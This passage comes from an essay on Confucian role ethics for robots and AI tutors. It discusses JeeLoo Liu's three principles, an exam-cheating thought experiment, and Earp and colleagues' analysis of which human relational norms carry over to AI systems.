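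The answers on hierarchy are similarly mixed. The symposium *How Would Feminist Concerns Fare in the Debate...* (Angle, Mattice and colleagues, 2023) discusses Ann Pang-White's proposal for a feminist ethics that combines roles with virtues and reinterprets traditional virtues such as chastity. Williams and colleagues suggest that robots should recognise the roles "spouse and spouse" instead of "husband and wife" and drop the patriarchal expectations. Confucians can also point out that a good subordinate objects when a superior is wrong. *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* uses Confucian ethics to argue that a robot should rebuke people who make unethical requests, even if this is impolite. A duty to object makes a hierarchy less dangerous, but it doesn't show that the superior deserves the position.

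Some wrongs do not seem to depend on any role. Pushing a stranger down the stairs is wrong whoever does it. Mencius, a follower of Confucius, taught that concern learned in close relationships extends naturally to strangers. This may explain how people come to care about strangers, but the push would be just as wrong if it came from someone who had never learned to care. Epictetus, a Greek Stoic, thought that everyone has a universal role as a human being in addition to local roles such as friend or teacher. His view allows every duty to come from a role, but a role that everyone holds towards everyone imposes the same duties as a universal rule. The universal role also excludes robots, unless one widens it from human beings to all agents.

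### Liu's three principles

In 2017, the philosopher JeeLoo Liu proposed three Confucian principles for robots, modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In outline, they are:

1. A robot must first and foremost fulfil its assigned role.
2. It should not do what would displease other people most, or what they would least prefer, if it has other options.
3. It must help other people improve morally, unless this would break one of the first two principles. It must also refuse to help with projects that would bring out people's evil qualities or produce immorality.

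In 2019, Zhu and colleagues praised the principles for combining the main elements of Confucian ethics. The principles suit Jesse's tutor well, because helping Jesse cheat would be bad teaching and would also assist something immoral.

They work less well when the assigned role is bad. Suppose the school makes the robot Jesse's personal assistant, with the job of doing whatever Jesse asks. During the exam, its role requires it to give the answer, but the last sentence of Liu's list requires it to refuse. Liu ranks the duty to help people improve below the duty to fulfil a role, but she doesn't do the same for the duty to refuse. The words "first and foremost" suggest that the role takes priority, in which case the robot helps Jesse cheat.

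*The Confucian Matador*, which the same three researchers wrote with a colleague a year after the 2019 paper, argues that principles like Liu's are unlikely to work as a robot's program. Decades of research on Asimov's laws suggest that a short list of universal principles is too ambiguous and too hard to compute with. The paper recommends using Liu's list to evaluate a finished design, by asking whether the robot fulfils its role, avoids causing great displeasure and encourages people's moral growth. In principle, a robot could pass this evaluation without storing any roles.

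Liu's principles are also deontic in form. They specify what the robot must do and what it should not do, so O and F could express them. Working out what counts as fulfilling a role is the difficult part.

### Which human norms carry over to AI

Liu's first principle depends on knowing what a robot's role requires. Earp and colleagues argue that only some of the norms for a human role carry over to a robot in that role. They consider the four functions that people expect relationships to serve, with "transaction" now replacing "reciprocity". They assume that present and near-future AI systems have no conscious experience.

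| Function | What an AI system can do | What does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Meet many of a person's needs without tiring | Needs of its own, and concern for the person's own sake |
| Transaction | Provide a service that someone pays for | Benefit to the system itself, since the provider receives the money and data |
| Hierarchy | Follow orders, or instruct and correct people | Possibly real authority, if authority requires moral responsibility |
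| Mating | Simulate flirtation and affection | Desire, attachment and reproduction |

An AI teacher that tells a class to hand in its homework may lack the authority to make this a duty. Earp and colleagues compare an AI without authority to a child who gives orders to her older siblings, who have no duty to obey however commanding she sounds. Earp and colleagues leave open whether an AI system could have real authority, but they expect some students and parents to come to treat a skilled AI teacher's instructions as binding anyway. A school could largely avoid the question by making it a rule that the AI teacher's instructions count as the school's own.

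The company behind an AI system can change how the system behaves at any time, and a human teacher's relationship with a student also has no exact counterpart to that company. After an update, the companion chatbot Replika stopped responding to sexual advances, and some users were distressed because the relationship they thought they had was gone. The 2022 norm format could record that a robot is Jesse's teacher, but not that a third party can change what kind of teacher it is.

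Earp and colleagues therefore recommend that providers state which roles a system is meant to have and which it should avoid. An AI tutor might offer limited emotional support, for example, but should not become a child's friend to a degree that interferes with teaching. They also think safeguards should vary with the relationship. With young children, the main risks concern dependence and emotional development, while adult learners may need protection mainly from hidden terms and unequal access. The European Union's AI Act instead groups educational systems by the activity they affect.

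These recommendations do not follow from the roles alone. The relational norms model explains norms as solutions to problems of cooperation, such as how people with unequal authority can work together. This explanation does not establish whether the norms are good, so Earp and colleagues add assumptions about benefits and harms to decide what an AI tutor should do.

Confucians disagree about whether a robot can hold a role in the full sense. Earp and colleagues note that a Confucian might urge caution about relationships with AI, because a machine without felt emotion or real human connection could disturb social harmony. Pak-Hang Wong, whom Zhu and colleagues quote in their 2019 paper, is more welcoming. He says personhood in Confucianism is something one achieves, so a robot could achieve it by taking on ethically relevant roles and duties as humans do.

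If Wong is right, "robot teacher" could become a role with its own norms. But people have little experience with robot teachers, so for now designers have to take the role's norms from somewhere else.
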